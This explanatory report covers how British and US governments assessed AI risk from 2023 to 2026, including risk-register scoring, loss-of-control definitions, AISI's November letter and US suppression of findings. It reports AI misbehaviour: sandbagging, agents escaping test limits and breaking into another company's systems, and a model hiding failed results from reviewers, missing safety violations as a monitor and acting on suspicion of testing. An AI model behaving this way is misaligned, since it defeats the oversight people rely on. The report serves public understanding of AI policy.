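# Government assessments of AI risk and why officials discount expert warnings

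## What is a government's own assessment of AI risk?

Governments routinely write assessments of what could go wrong for their countries, how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Officials use them to decide which emergencies to plan for, what research to fund and which laws to propose. These assessments now cover risks from artificial intelligence (AI), including criminals using AI to break into computer systems, financial instability, and the possibility that people could lose control of AI systems.

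An *internal assessment* is a judgement of risk that officials write or commission to inform the government's own decisions, even if the government later publishes it. The *public position* is what ministers and spokespeople say the government believes. Outside experts in universities, AI companies and independent institutes have their own views and often disagree with each other. *Advisers* inform decisions made by *decision-makers*, who are the ministers, presidents, legislators or senior officials with authority to act. *Discounting* a warning means giving it less weight than the people who issued it intended, which may be a mistake or sensible.

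An invented example shows how the three views can differ. Academics survey specialists, whose median answer is a 10% chance that AI agents will bring down a country's card payments within ten years. Finance ministry analysts put the chance at 1–5% in a restricted paper. The minister tells parliament that the payment system is among the most resilient in the world. All three could be honest, because the academics asked about any outage over ten years, the analysts asked about an outage of three days or more over the next five, and the minister was describing the system as it was at the time. It would be a mistake to attribute the gap between the two estimates to complacency before both groups had answered the same question.

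### Who writes the assessments, and what they can see

A *risk register* is a list of risks, each with an owner and usually with scores for likelihood and impact. In Britain, the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government, oversees a classified register called the National Security Risk Assessment. Other departments own and score the individual risks. The American equivalent is the Strategic National Risk Assessment. According to Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies use an economic threshold in it to identify national-level events. Registers are useful for comparing risks as different as a flood, a strike and a cyber attack, because they put them all on one scale, but they work badly for risks that are slow, distant or unprecedented.

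Intelligence assessments come from analysts in the security and intelligence agencies, who can draw on secret sources. They are best at judging what an adversary wants and is able to do, but only some AI risks involve an adversary. In a public speech in October 2025, quoted by the House of Lords Library, Sir Ken McCallum, head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, raised the risk of autonomous systems escaping human oversight. He added that AI may never "mean" us harm but that ignoring its potential to cause harm would be reckless. When a model malfunctions, there is no hostile plan for an agency to uncover, and much of the best evidence is held by the company.

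Technical tests provide a different kind of evidence. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, gives models tasks and records how far they get. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI grouped its autonomy tasks into basic precursor skills, simplified AI research and simplified self-replication, which means a model copying itself onto other computers. In cyber security, AISI tracks the length of the tasks that AI can finish unaided. That length had been doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it was doubling every five months or less, as Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The first rate multiplies task length almost threefold in a year, and the second more than fivefold. These tests measure what a model can do under test conditions, but not how many criminals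 will use it or whether a hospital's defences will hold. A model may also hide its abilities by underperforming on purpose, which is called "sandbagging".

Finance ministries and central banks write the fourth kind, economic and financial stability analyses. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) sets out the view of its Financial Policy Committee, which identifies and reduces risks to the financial system. In November 2026 the Bank estimated that the largest technology firms would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds that year, around 8% of all bond-market borrowing by investment-grade companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The committee also considered the risk that many AI agents could amplify market swings by reacting to the same information at once, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns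 over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Analysts like these can see debts and exposures very well, but they have no special insight into what the next model will be able to do. They would largely miss a dangerous system that did not move prices or interrupt payments.

### How the National Risk Register scores a risk

The British government publishes a version of its risk register, the National Risk Register, along with the method. The *National Risk Register 2026* appeared in July of that year, and *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) counts 95 risks in it, eight of them linked scenarios.

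The department responsible for a risk starts with a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst plausible version of the event after excluding highly unlikely variations. It then estimates how likely this scenario is to happen at least once in a fixed period and, separately, how much damage it would do, and converts each estimate to a score from 1 to 5. The 2026 guide and the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) use the same likelihood bands, and the register also gives sample thresholds for impact.

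| Score | Likelihood in the period | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | more than 25% | more than 1,000 | tens of billions of pounds |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 1 | less than 0.2% | 1–8 | millions |

A risk can have separate scores for likelihood and impact. The pandemic entry in 2026 has a 4 for likelihood and a 5 for impact, on the assumption that up to half the population falls ill.

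Assessors estimate likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards but over two years for malicious acts, because threats from people change faster. The same score can therefore mean different yearly odds. A 5% chance works out to about 1% a year over five years and about 2.5% a year over two. For malicious acts, assessors weigh the attackers' intent, their capability and the target's vulnerability. They then convert the result into a percentage using the intelligence agencies' probability yardstick, an official table that ties words such as "unlikely" to numbers.

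Impact covers seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Assessors score each from 0 to 5 and combine the results. They also give a confidence rating, which reflects the quality of the underlying evidence and assumptions. Each risk's chart shows this rating as lines extending from the plotted point.

Both scales are roughly logarithmic, so very different risks fit on one page. But the top score for deaths and the bottom score for likelihood are open-ended. An accident that kills 1,500 people and an event that ends human life would both score 5 on deaths, and a chance of one in a thousand gets the same 1 as a chance of one in a billion. This is tolerable for an emergency planner, since the response to any event above a certain size draws on the same hospitals and army. The scales are a poor fit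 for anyone whose whole argument is about a small probability of an enormous loss.

The choice of scenario matters too. Under internal guidance made public by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), risk owners had to base each worst case on suitable background material, such as intelligence reports, accurate datasets and historical precedent. This sensibly discourages fanciful scenarios, but it also favours events that have happened before. Before 2023, the published register's pandemic scenario assumed an influenza-like illness. The government explains that a plan for flu should overlap considerably with a plan for other respiratory diseases. It has since begun to use several varied scenarios for a single risk.

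An expert and an assessor might also appear to be far apart, even if they agree about everything, because they use different time horizons. Suppose an expert sees a 10% chance of some AI catastrophe over twenty years. If the danger is the same every year, the chance over five years is about 2.6%, which gets a likelihood score of 3. If nearly all of the danger falls in the second decade, the five-year chance could be below 0.2%, which gets a score of 1.

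### Acute and chronic risks

This scoring applies only to *acute* risks, which are sudden events that would need an emergency response. The British government separately assesses *chronic* risks, which are long-running problems that wear down security, the economy or people's way of life. It classes AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antibiotic resistance.

The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science assessed 26 chronic risks in a separate report. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* argues that these risks are too systemic and long-lasting for the usual probability estimates to work well. The two offices reviewed the literature, ran workshops on possible futures and mapped which risks would trigger or worsen others. The analysis gives no percentages and does not place the risks on the matrix, so readers cannot tell from it whether AI ranks above or below a pandemic.

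That seems right for something like a slow loss of skills or the spread of misinformation, where a single number would add little. It is less obviously right for an AI failure that unfolds in hours and needs an emergency response, which is close to the government's own description of an acute risk. The 2026 rules link the two processes by requiring departments to show how chronic risks, including AI, feed into the acute events they are responsible for, so faster, cheaper AI-assisted hacking can raise the score of a cyber attack. An AI system acting on nobody's behalf is harder to fit in, because there is no accident record and no attacker whose intent can be assessed.

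### What "loss of control" means

*Loss of control* means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control. The House of Lords Library, following the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, distinguishes between passive and active loss of control. In the passive form, people stop supervising a system properly because its decisions are too fast or too opaque, they trust it too much, or competitors who supervise less are pulling ahead. In the active form, the system undermines supervision. Somebody may have designed it to do so, or it may be *misaligned*, meaning that it behaves in ways that conflict with people's intentions.

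Beyond this rough idea there is no agreed definition. Stix and colleagues reviewed the existing definitions and found that they differ on how capable the system must be and whether people could ever recover control. A bill before the US Senate would count a system that operates beyond the scope its developers intended, whereas a group of scientists who met in Singapore required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues propose three degrees instead: deviations that are fairly easy to contain, "bounded" cases that cause great damage but can still be contained, perhaps at great cost, and "strict" cases that are permanent, such as human extinction. An assessor who includes the deviations will report a much higher probability than one who counts only the strict cases, and the two may not notice that they are using different definitions.

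### From evidence to action

The invented payments paper, for example, begins with evidence, such as a test in which a new model finds flaws in banking software. An analyst then drafts a judgement: what could happen, how probable it is and how confident the analyst is. The draft next goes through clearance, where managers, lawyers, other departments with a stake and the owners of any secret source must agree to the text, and any of them may ask for softer wording. Someone then cuts the twelve pages to one paragraph for the minister, who receives many others and may not read it. The final stage is action, which might be money, an order, a law or a deliberate decision to wait.

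A warning can fail in two ways. It may never reach a minister in usable form, because it stalled in clearance, lost its main point in the summary, or was too vague from the start to act on. Or it may arrive clearly and lead to no action, perhaps because of cost, politics, a lack of legal power or disagreement. Better drafting and a shorter chain between author and minister might fix the first problem but would do little for the second. A minister who weighs a clear warning and rejects it has not necessarily failed.

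A recent British warning went through these steps unusually fast. AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, briefed the Prime Minister in a four-page letter dated Sunday 29 November (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The next day Burnham cited the letter before a committee of MPs, had it published and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). This response cannot be attributed to the letter alone, because a cyber attack that ministers believed to be AI-assisted had knocked services at the work and pensions department offline only days before. The public record also does not show how many earlier warnings had stalled.

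The directors wrote that they "remain highly uncertain" whether AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, and Burnham read that phrase aloud to the committee, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). His office's press release kept his line about a "dangerous tipping point" but left out the uncertainty, which shows that summaries can omit doubts as well as warnings.

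### How outsiders find out

Most internal assessments never become public, and those that do come out by a few routes, each with its own bias.

Governments publish some of their own assessments of AI risk. The British risk register is written to help emergency planners and businesses. It groups the most sensitive risks by theme and plots only the average score for each group, which can hide a severe risk among milder ones. It also omits some highly sensitive areas.

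Members of parliament can also ask. In February 2026 one of them wanted to know whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis (2026), in a written answer headed *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office that the register referred to AI as a chronic risk, and then disclosed that the science and technology department kept an AI risk register of its own which did include such scenarios. He gave no scores. A companion question asked that department how it defined loss of control and whether other departments shared the definition. Kanishka Narayan (2026), in another answer headed *Artificial Intelligence*, said that many experts took the possibility seriously, described AISI's research and offered no definition. Answers of this kind can establish that an assessment exists, and seldom much about what is in it. (The government has since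 abolished the department and split its work three ways.)

Leaks and public inquiries reveal more. But leakers tend to pick documents that embarrass someone, and inquiries, which can compel officials to hand over drafts and emails, normally follow a disaster, often years later. Both therefore favour warnings that proved right and were ignored. Warnings that ministers heeded in time and false alarms they rightly set aside leave much less of a trace, so it is very hard to tell from the public record how often discounting a warning is a mistake.

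## How did British assessments change from 2023 to 2026?

British officials accepted in 2023 that people might one day lose control of AI. Over the next three years, they came to treat this as a nearer possibility. They tested models for some of the abilities involved, added the risk to a departmental register and began to plan for it as an emergency. In November 2026, they warned the Prime Minister that AI might advance faster than the means of controlling it. The law on the companies that build the most capable models barely changed in that time.

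### 2023: very unlikely, but impossible to rule out

The Government Office for Science, which gives ministers scientific advice, published a paper in October 2023 on the future risks of *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The office reported that many experts thought a threat to humanity's survival very unlikely, but it found too little evidence to rule one out. To pose one, a model would have to gain some control over important systems, such as weapons or finance, and then be able to manipulate them while defeating people's attempts to stop it.

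The two findings are compatible, but ministers could cite the experts' doubts as a reason to wait or the lack of evidence against the threat as a reason to act. The office gave no probability for the experts' view, which might have meant one chance in fifty or one in a million.

An annex based on intelligence assessments covered generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and computer code, but only up to 2025. It concluded that the technology was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones, though it would probably make some threats faster and larger. The short horizon suited analysts who study today's criminals and hostile states, and left the longer-term question to the scientists.

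The government's public position was close to these assessments. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said in a speech that humanity could lose control of AI completely "in the most unlikely but extreme cases", as The Herald reported. He also argued that companies should not be left to assess their own work and that only governments could properly assess the risk to national security. His answer, quoted in Business Recorder, was "not to rush to regulate" and to build up the state's ability to understand and test models, which led to the creation of AISI.

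*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the government's founding paper for the institute, was blunter than the Prime Minister. It said that "our ability to develop powerful systems outpaces our ability to make them safe". AISI's directors told another prime minister something very similar three years later. In 2023, however, the statement described the state of research, and the paper proposed understanding the systems better first.

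The August 2023 National Risk Register had already listed AI as a chronic risk. Its examples were fairly mild, such as more disinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness.

### 2025: the models themselves

When ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name in February 2025, they kept loss of control in its remit, alongside threats from criminals and hostile states. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Kyle wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people using them, that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, and that the country must not ignore them.

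The *Chronic Risks Analysis* of the same year confirmed AI as a chronic, or long-running, risk. Chronic risks have no worst-case scenarios, so ministers could mention loss of control in letters and speeches without giving emergency planners anything to prepare for.

In a speech in October 2025, Sir Ken McCallum brought AI risk into MI5's public account of its work. He did not estimate how likely the danger was.

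AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* followed in December. The House of Lords Library quotes its finding that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control "are improving". Officials had relied on expert opinion in 2023, but now they had their own measurements, although these covered only what models could do. The library notes that nobody knows how quickly such abilities will advance or whether AI systems would use them, and that experts disagree about whether and when active loss of control will become a significant risk.

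### The register that stayed private

The most specific disclosure of this period came on 25 February 2026, when Jarvis mentioned the loss-of-control scenarios in the technology department's register in reply to a question from Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP. Officials had evidently gone beyond a general remark about long-term risk and written down ways in which control could be lost.

No published version of that register is known, so outsiders cannot tell how many scenarios it contains, how likely officials thought them or whether the scores have changed. Kanishka Narayan's answer in March did not define loss of control, which made the entry even harder to interpret. The entry might refer to an AI agent that briefly exceeds its permissions or to a permanent catastrophe. It is also unclear which successor to the abolished department now keeps the register.

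A departmental risk register is weaker than the national one. Listing a risk there can make someone in the department responsible for it, but does not require the rest of government to compare it with pandemics and power cuts. Mohamed had asked about the national register, and its July 2026 edition still treated AI as a chronic risk.

### Spring 2026: a quick response on hacking

Ministers spoke much more readily about cyber attacks. In *AI cyber threats*, a letter to business leaders dated 15 April, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) said that new models could increasingly do work that once required rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software. Liz Kendall was then technology secretary. The letter drew on a test by AISI, which, the law firm Wiggin reports, had found Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model.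 Anthropic had held Mythos back from general release and given it to selected users, including AISI.

So ministers could quickly tell the public about a test result in their own words, and give advice with it. It helped that the danger was familiar. Businesses already had security staff, and ministers could tell them what to do.

The government's position on the models themselves changed less. Narayan, then a junior minister, told the Commons on 20 May that the government was building up AISI, developing an industry to check AI products and ensuring "robust regulation at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief. Under that approach, a health regulator supervises AI in hospitals and a financial regulator supervises it in banks, but no regulator is responsible for the underlying model. The next question was about scientists' warnings that advanced AI could pose existential risks comparable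 to nuclear or biological threats. It is unclear how point-of-use regulation would deal with harm that a system causes before anyone sells it to a hospital or a bank.

Specialists at the AI Security Institute (AISI) were by then working on that kind of failure. The next day, AISI released a report on whether AI systems would become harder to oversee and how oversight could degrade. The following week, the Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) quoted Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer and an adviser on AI to Keir Starmer, then prime minister. She said the speed of the technology relative to "institutions like governments that have to respond" kept her up at night. Downing Street had therefore been exposed to the worry before the summer, although the government's public position did not reflect it.

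### Summer and autumn: planning for an incident

In July, AI agents that an American developer was testing escaped their limits and broke into another company's systems. Andy Burnham became Britain's prime minister in the week of 23 July (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026).

Members of Parliament pressed for a British response. In a letter of 4 September on the UK Parliament website, a committee chair asked Narayan, by then an AI minister who attended cabinet, how the government had assessed the incident and whether the rules for reporting such incidents were adequate. On 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that a meeting requested in July had not been confirmed until that week. Ministers made a written statement to Parliament the same day (HCWS314).

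Burnham's language was still restrained. He acknowledged "risks to national security" in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The expert in that headline, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, had put the risk of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Burnham was not responding to that estimate but to a question about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. The report exposed a weakness in the British approach, because AISI's tests are the government's best source of independent evidence on new models and a company could apparently decline to supply one.

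The clearest change in policy came on 12 October, when the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would explore changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The aim was to protect essential services from AI-related risks, including loss of control, "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". Narayan had not defined loss of control in March, and this short definition covers only the active form.

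The Cabinet Office also announced work by AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Officials would also look at how companies could identify and report near misses. The Cabinet Office said this was because a major incident involving agents could unfold faster and spread wider than those governments are designed to handle. Officials were now planning for AI as an acute risk, although the National Risk Register still listed it as chronic.

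Narayan's tone had changed too. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, and he told AI companies that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. But nearly all the specific measures were things to "explore", "consider" or "look at". Only the use of AI in cyber defence was already under way, and two pilots had helped officials find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems.

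### AISI's letter of 29 November

de Zoete and Burnikell built their letter to Burnham around AI's growing part in its own development. They told him that companies were now using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence of this speeding up development, as Self (2026), in *Burnham*, reports. The process has a natural end point called *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds more capable AI without any human involvement. The directors described it as "highly uncertain" how far things would go and whether they would reach that point.

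*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the directors most fully on safety methods. They knew of no method for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and they found "no reliable evidence" that current techniques could make more capable systems safe. The Straits Times adds that they saw "significant limitations" in the methods now in use.

The directors thought AI systems might take over more of the work of AI development, and that this work might accelerate, while people became less able to monitor those systems. They therefore believed, while admitting high uncertainty, that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They added that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way".

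The first claim has the most support. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, cites Anthropic's figures. By August 2026, AI systems were completing 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Faisal reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares.

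Outside evidence also came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which had investigated how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The threshold is met when overall progress, plausibly because of automation, reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

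The claim about safety methods differs because it reports an absence of evidence. Current techniques might work on stronger models, but nobody has shown that they will. Faisal describes an AISI evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers. The model also missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51% when it could also see the written reasoning. In 85% of runs, it suspected that it was being tested. A test is much less useful if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, and using one model to supervise another is less reassuring if the supervisor misses so many violations.

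The conclusion about losing the race is the hardest to use, because a minister could read it as a 20% chance or a 70% chance. In the passages that became widely known, the directors gave neither a percentage nor a term from the intelligence agencies' probability yardstick. "We believe" suggests that they thought the outcome more likely than not, but "could" suggests only that it was possible, and "highly uncertain" might describe either the odds or the quality of the evidence.

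Their remark about timing matters more for a decision. If proof arrives only after the acceleration has begun, waiting for it means choosing to respond late. One problem with this argument is that a lack of clear evidence can then never offer much reassurance. The figures from Anthropic and METR partly address this, since they show that people can measure at least part of the process as it happens.

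The passages that Burnham read out or the press quoted contain judgements about the technology, but no requests for a law, more money or a pause in development. The AI Security Institute's separate *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, suggests what developers could do and what evidence would help governments and the public keep track. Its tone is also calmer than the letter's. It notes that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

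### What Burnham told the committee

Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked Burnham about companies using AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop". Burnham then read two passages of the letter to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of other Commons committees. Byrne (2026) published a transcript of the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

After the first passage, which calls the prospect of recursive self-improvement highly uncertain, Burnham added that it had "come a lot closer in recent months". The two statements can both be true, but the claim that the prospect was approaching quickly was Burnham's own. The Prime Minister's Office went further in its press release, describing progress as "much faster than anyone expected", although many researchers had predicted rapid progress for years.

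Burnham then said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November alone than in the previous six months combined. The rise is striking, though part of it could come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. The attacks also involve a different risk from loss of control. Criminals who use AI to break into a government department control their tools, so their success is weak evidence about whether an AI system would escape its developers. Burnham presented the attacks and the earlier evidence as signs that "something is changing", which is fair as a general remark, but the attacks support the loss-of-control argument less than this suggests.

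He proposed four principles for international agreement:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts, possibly working inside the companies, check that developers are managing the risks
- developers build AI for good purposes and keep it from bad actors

Byrne asked whether the companies would cooperate, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence. Burnham replied that people in the companies were worried about the pace and were telling him that intervention was needed.

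### Why the language changed

AISI's test results explain the gradual change in its documents better than they explain the sudden change in ministers' statements. The institute reported in December 2025 that AI models were getting better at evading control, and in May 2026 it studied the weakening of oversight. Yet the government still told the Commons that May that AI should be regulated at the point of use. Only the April hacking result led ministers to give a prompt and specific warning.

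The October measures closely match the July incident. After agents escaped a test, the government began work on incidents involving agents. Five weeks after MPs asked about reporting requirements, officials were looking at the reporting of near misses. Ministers no longer had to rely on a forecast alone, because a limited version of what it described had happened. The attack on the work and pensions department probably added urgency in November, but it cannot explain why Burnham spoke about AI that builds itself.

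The effect of the incident is hard to separate from that of the change of prime minister, since both came in July. Narayan was a minister under both Starmer and Burnham, and he moved from supporting regulation at the point of use in May to supporting legislation "wherever necessary" in October. A new minister with different convictions therefore cannot explain the shift, but a new prime minister who allowed him to say more could. Burnham had also promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies, well before AISI wrote to him. But Starmer's own adviser had already voiced much the same concern, so Burnham's arrival may have changed what the government was willing to say in public more than what its specialists thought.

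Outside pressure is the explanation with the most direct testimony to support it. Burnham told the committee that conversations with AI companies, AISI and other leaders had led to his intervention. His office says he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, the day before the letter arrived, so he was probably preparing to say something anyway. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that leading academics and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic had urged governments in September to act on the risk of an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration caused by automated AI research. Byrne's committee had published its own report on 18 November.

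A politician's account of his own reasons is weak evidence by itself, and pressure of this kind was not new. In 2023 Sunak quoted a warning about extinction from hundreds of experts and still declined to hurry into regulation. In 2026, unlike in 2023, the companies had figures showing AI doing a substantial share of their research. It seems most likely that the July incident prompted the planning in October, and that evidence of AI accelerating its own development, which reached Burnham through both AISI and the companies, prompted the stronger language in November. Burnham's personal interest probably made that language easier to use. Successive versions of the technology department's register would be a good test of this explanation, because they would show whether officials raised their own estimates before or after July.

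### The promised law

Labour had already promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" in its 2024 manifesto, which Ritchie quotes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. Ritchie argues that the pledge rested heavily on hypothetical abilities when Labour made it, and that models like Mythos have since made those abilities real. On that view, the case for the law has grown stronger, though the law has not appeared.

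Eleven days before AISI's letter, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten remaining gaps. The first was the need to define the harms and decide which risks are acceptable. Others included the lack of statutory powers to access models, of mandatory incident reporting and of a power to stop dangerous development. The committee also stated, without AISI's hedges, that the most capable models were "advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks".

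In October ministers talked of using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the government's main vehicle, and the rules around it to deal with loss of control. But the bill is a cyber security measure that mostly covers organisations an attacker might target. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and managed IT providers, and requires all these organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The amendment that Burnham announced on 30 November would commit the government only to reviewing whether its own services should come under the new rules.

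Burnham offered money more readily. The Budget had put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. AISI was to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 met in Miami in December. There is a reasonable case for seeking agreement abroad first, since the leading developers are mostly American and a British law might lead them to keep their models out of Britain. But the four principles are not yet binding. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but a company can still refuse to hand over its latest model.

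## What did the US government do with its specialists' findings?

In 2026, American officials tested AI models, set up a system for testing more of them and briefly forced two off the market. They also let the public see less of what their specialists found. A standards agency had already shelved a study of weaknesses in AI systems. In June, administration officials told the government's main AI testing office to stop publishing reports on models. In July, the Treasury disowned a draft by its analysts about an AI bubble. By November, staff at the testing office were informally answering to the White House.

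Officials may have suppressed findings because they were politically awkward. They may also have had a good reason to keep some findings secret, since those could help an attacker. Or senior officials may have understood the findings but cared more about other risks. Officials protecting dangerous details would still share them with colleagues who needed them, and would have no reason to withhold harmless results. Officials who only weighed the risks differently could publish the findings and explain why they disagreed.

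### The study that NIST never published

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards within the Commerce Department, completed but never published a report on a *red-teaming* exercise, in which testers try to make AI systems misbehave. WIRED revealed this in 2025. Several people familiar with the matter told the magazine that the report was withheld to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

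On this account, officials kept quiet about what they guessed their next bosses would dislike, without being ordered to. The reluctance also predated the new administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing similar studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden, and compared the situation to the suppression of research on climate change and tobacco.

The guess was only partly right. The Trump administration's AI action plan, published in July 2025, called for the same kind of red-teaming. But it also called for NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" and "climate change" from its framework for managing AI risk. The administration might therefore have liked the study's method but objected to its vocabulary.

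The government seems more likely to have suppressed the findings for political reasons than to have withheld them for security or rejected them on their merits, though the evidence comes from anonymous sources. Those sources gave WIRED a political reason, although a list of ways to break AI systems could also be sensitive. There is no sign that a senior official studied the findings and disagreed with them.

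### The Treasury's draft on an AI bubble

The Treasury draft concerned financial risk, not the safety of AI models. It raised the concern that AI companies would earn too little to justify the money invested in them, whether or not their products worked as intended.

NOTUS's *Treasury Has an Internal Report Warning About the Dangers* revealed that career analysts had written an internal Treasury report on the AI market for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh and several financial regulators. The analysts compared the market to the dotcom boom, the surge in internet shares that ended in a crash in the early 2000s, and found that AI firms were more deeply embedded in the economy than the dotcom companies had been. The industry consisted of a few closely connected firms that relied heavily on private financing and had put huge sums into data centres. Much of the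 financial system therefore depended on AI meeting expectations for productivity and profit.

Growth could stall because of electricity shortages, supply problems or geopolitical tension, or because companies could not make enough money from their products. Firms would then cut back and investors would lose confidence. The damage would reach banks, hedge funds, private lenders, chip makers and utilities. Small investors had less at stake than in the dotcom years, so more of the losses would fall on large institutions that matter for financial stability.

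Some findings were reassuring. Many leading AI companies were mature and profitable, with healthier balance sheets and less speculative valuations than their dotcom predecessors. The analysts thought these strengths could soften the effects if the bubble burst. They expected a less immediate crash than in the early 2000s, followed by slower growth.

Bessent used the same comparison differently, holding up the productivity gains of the dotcom era as a target in a speech in New York on 25 June. "Could we do at least that?" he asked. "Can we do maybe more?" He praised the largest technology firms for investing $750 billion in AI that year. He also said he had told other leaders at a recent G7 meeting, where some had raised concerns about safety and job losses, that the biggest risk was China getting ahead.

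Bessent and his analysts could both be right, because a technology can make workers more productive and still ruin many of the people who financed it, as the internet did. But Bessent's optimistic account left out his analysts' finding that the financial system would be in trouble if the gains he hoped for arrived late.

When NOTUS asked about the draft, a Treasury spokesperson dismissed the findings as unvetted and unrepresentative of the department's policies or views. The spokesperson said the "official position" was that AI would be "a key driver of America's new Golden Age". The reply, as NOTUS quoted it, did not identify any errors in the draft. The draft had not completed the approval process, but the analysts had finished it weeks earlier and were waiting for the Treasury itself to approve it.

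The case mostly fits the explanation that people weighed risks differently. Bessent had openly stated priorities that differed from the draft's. Suppression is harder to establish, because the draft was still awaiting approval and the people who wrote it expected the public to see it eventually. A finance ministry also has a legitimate reason for caution, since an official warning about a bubble could cause investors to sell. But the spokesperson did not give that reason, and the Bank of England has published its own concerns about AI financing. The delay may have mattered more to regulators than to the public, because regulators could have acted on the analysis.

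### Testing agreements and an executive order

Bessent was far more receptive to warnings about hacking. He worried about what Mythos, the Anthropic model that had also alarmed British ministers, could do to the financial sector. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles listened to these concerns and helped reopen communication with Anthropic. The company had fallen out with the administration after refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

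Others in the administration were changing their minds too. In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, met twice with industry about the security risks of advanced models. Officials also discussed having the Pentagon lead safety tests of AI for federal, state and local government, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

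The Commerce Department already had a testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST and began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued in renegotiated form. Later that month, the Commerce Department deleted the web page describing the new agreements and gave no explanation, but testing continued, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

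The spy agencies and the Commerce Department also disagreed over who should do the testing, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). Trump largely settled the dispute in the spy agencies' favour on 2 June, when he signed Executive Order 14409.

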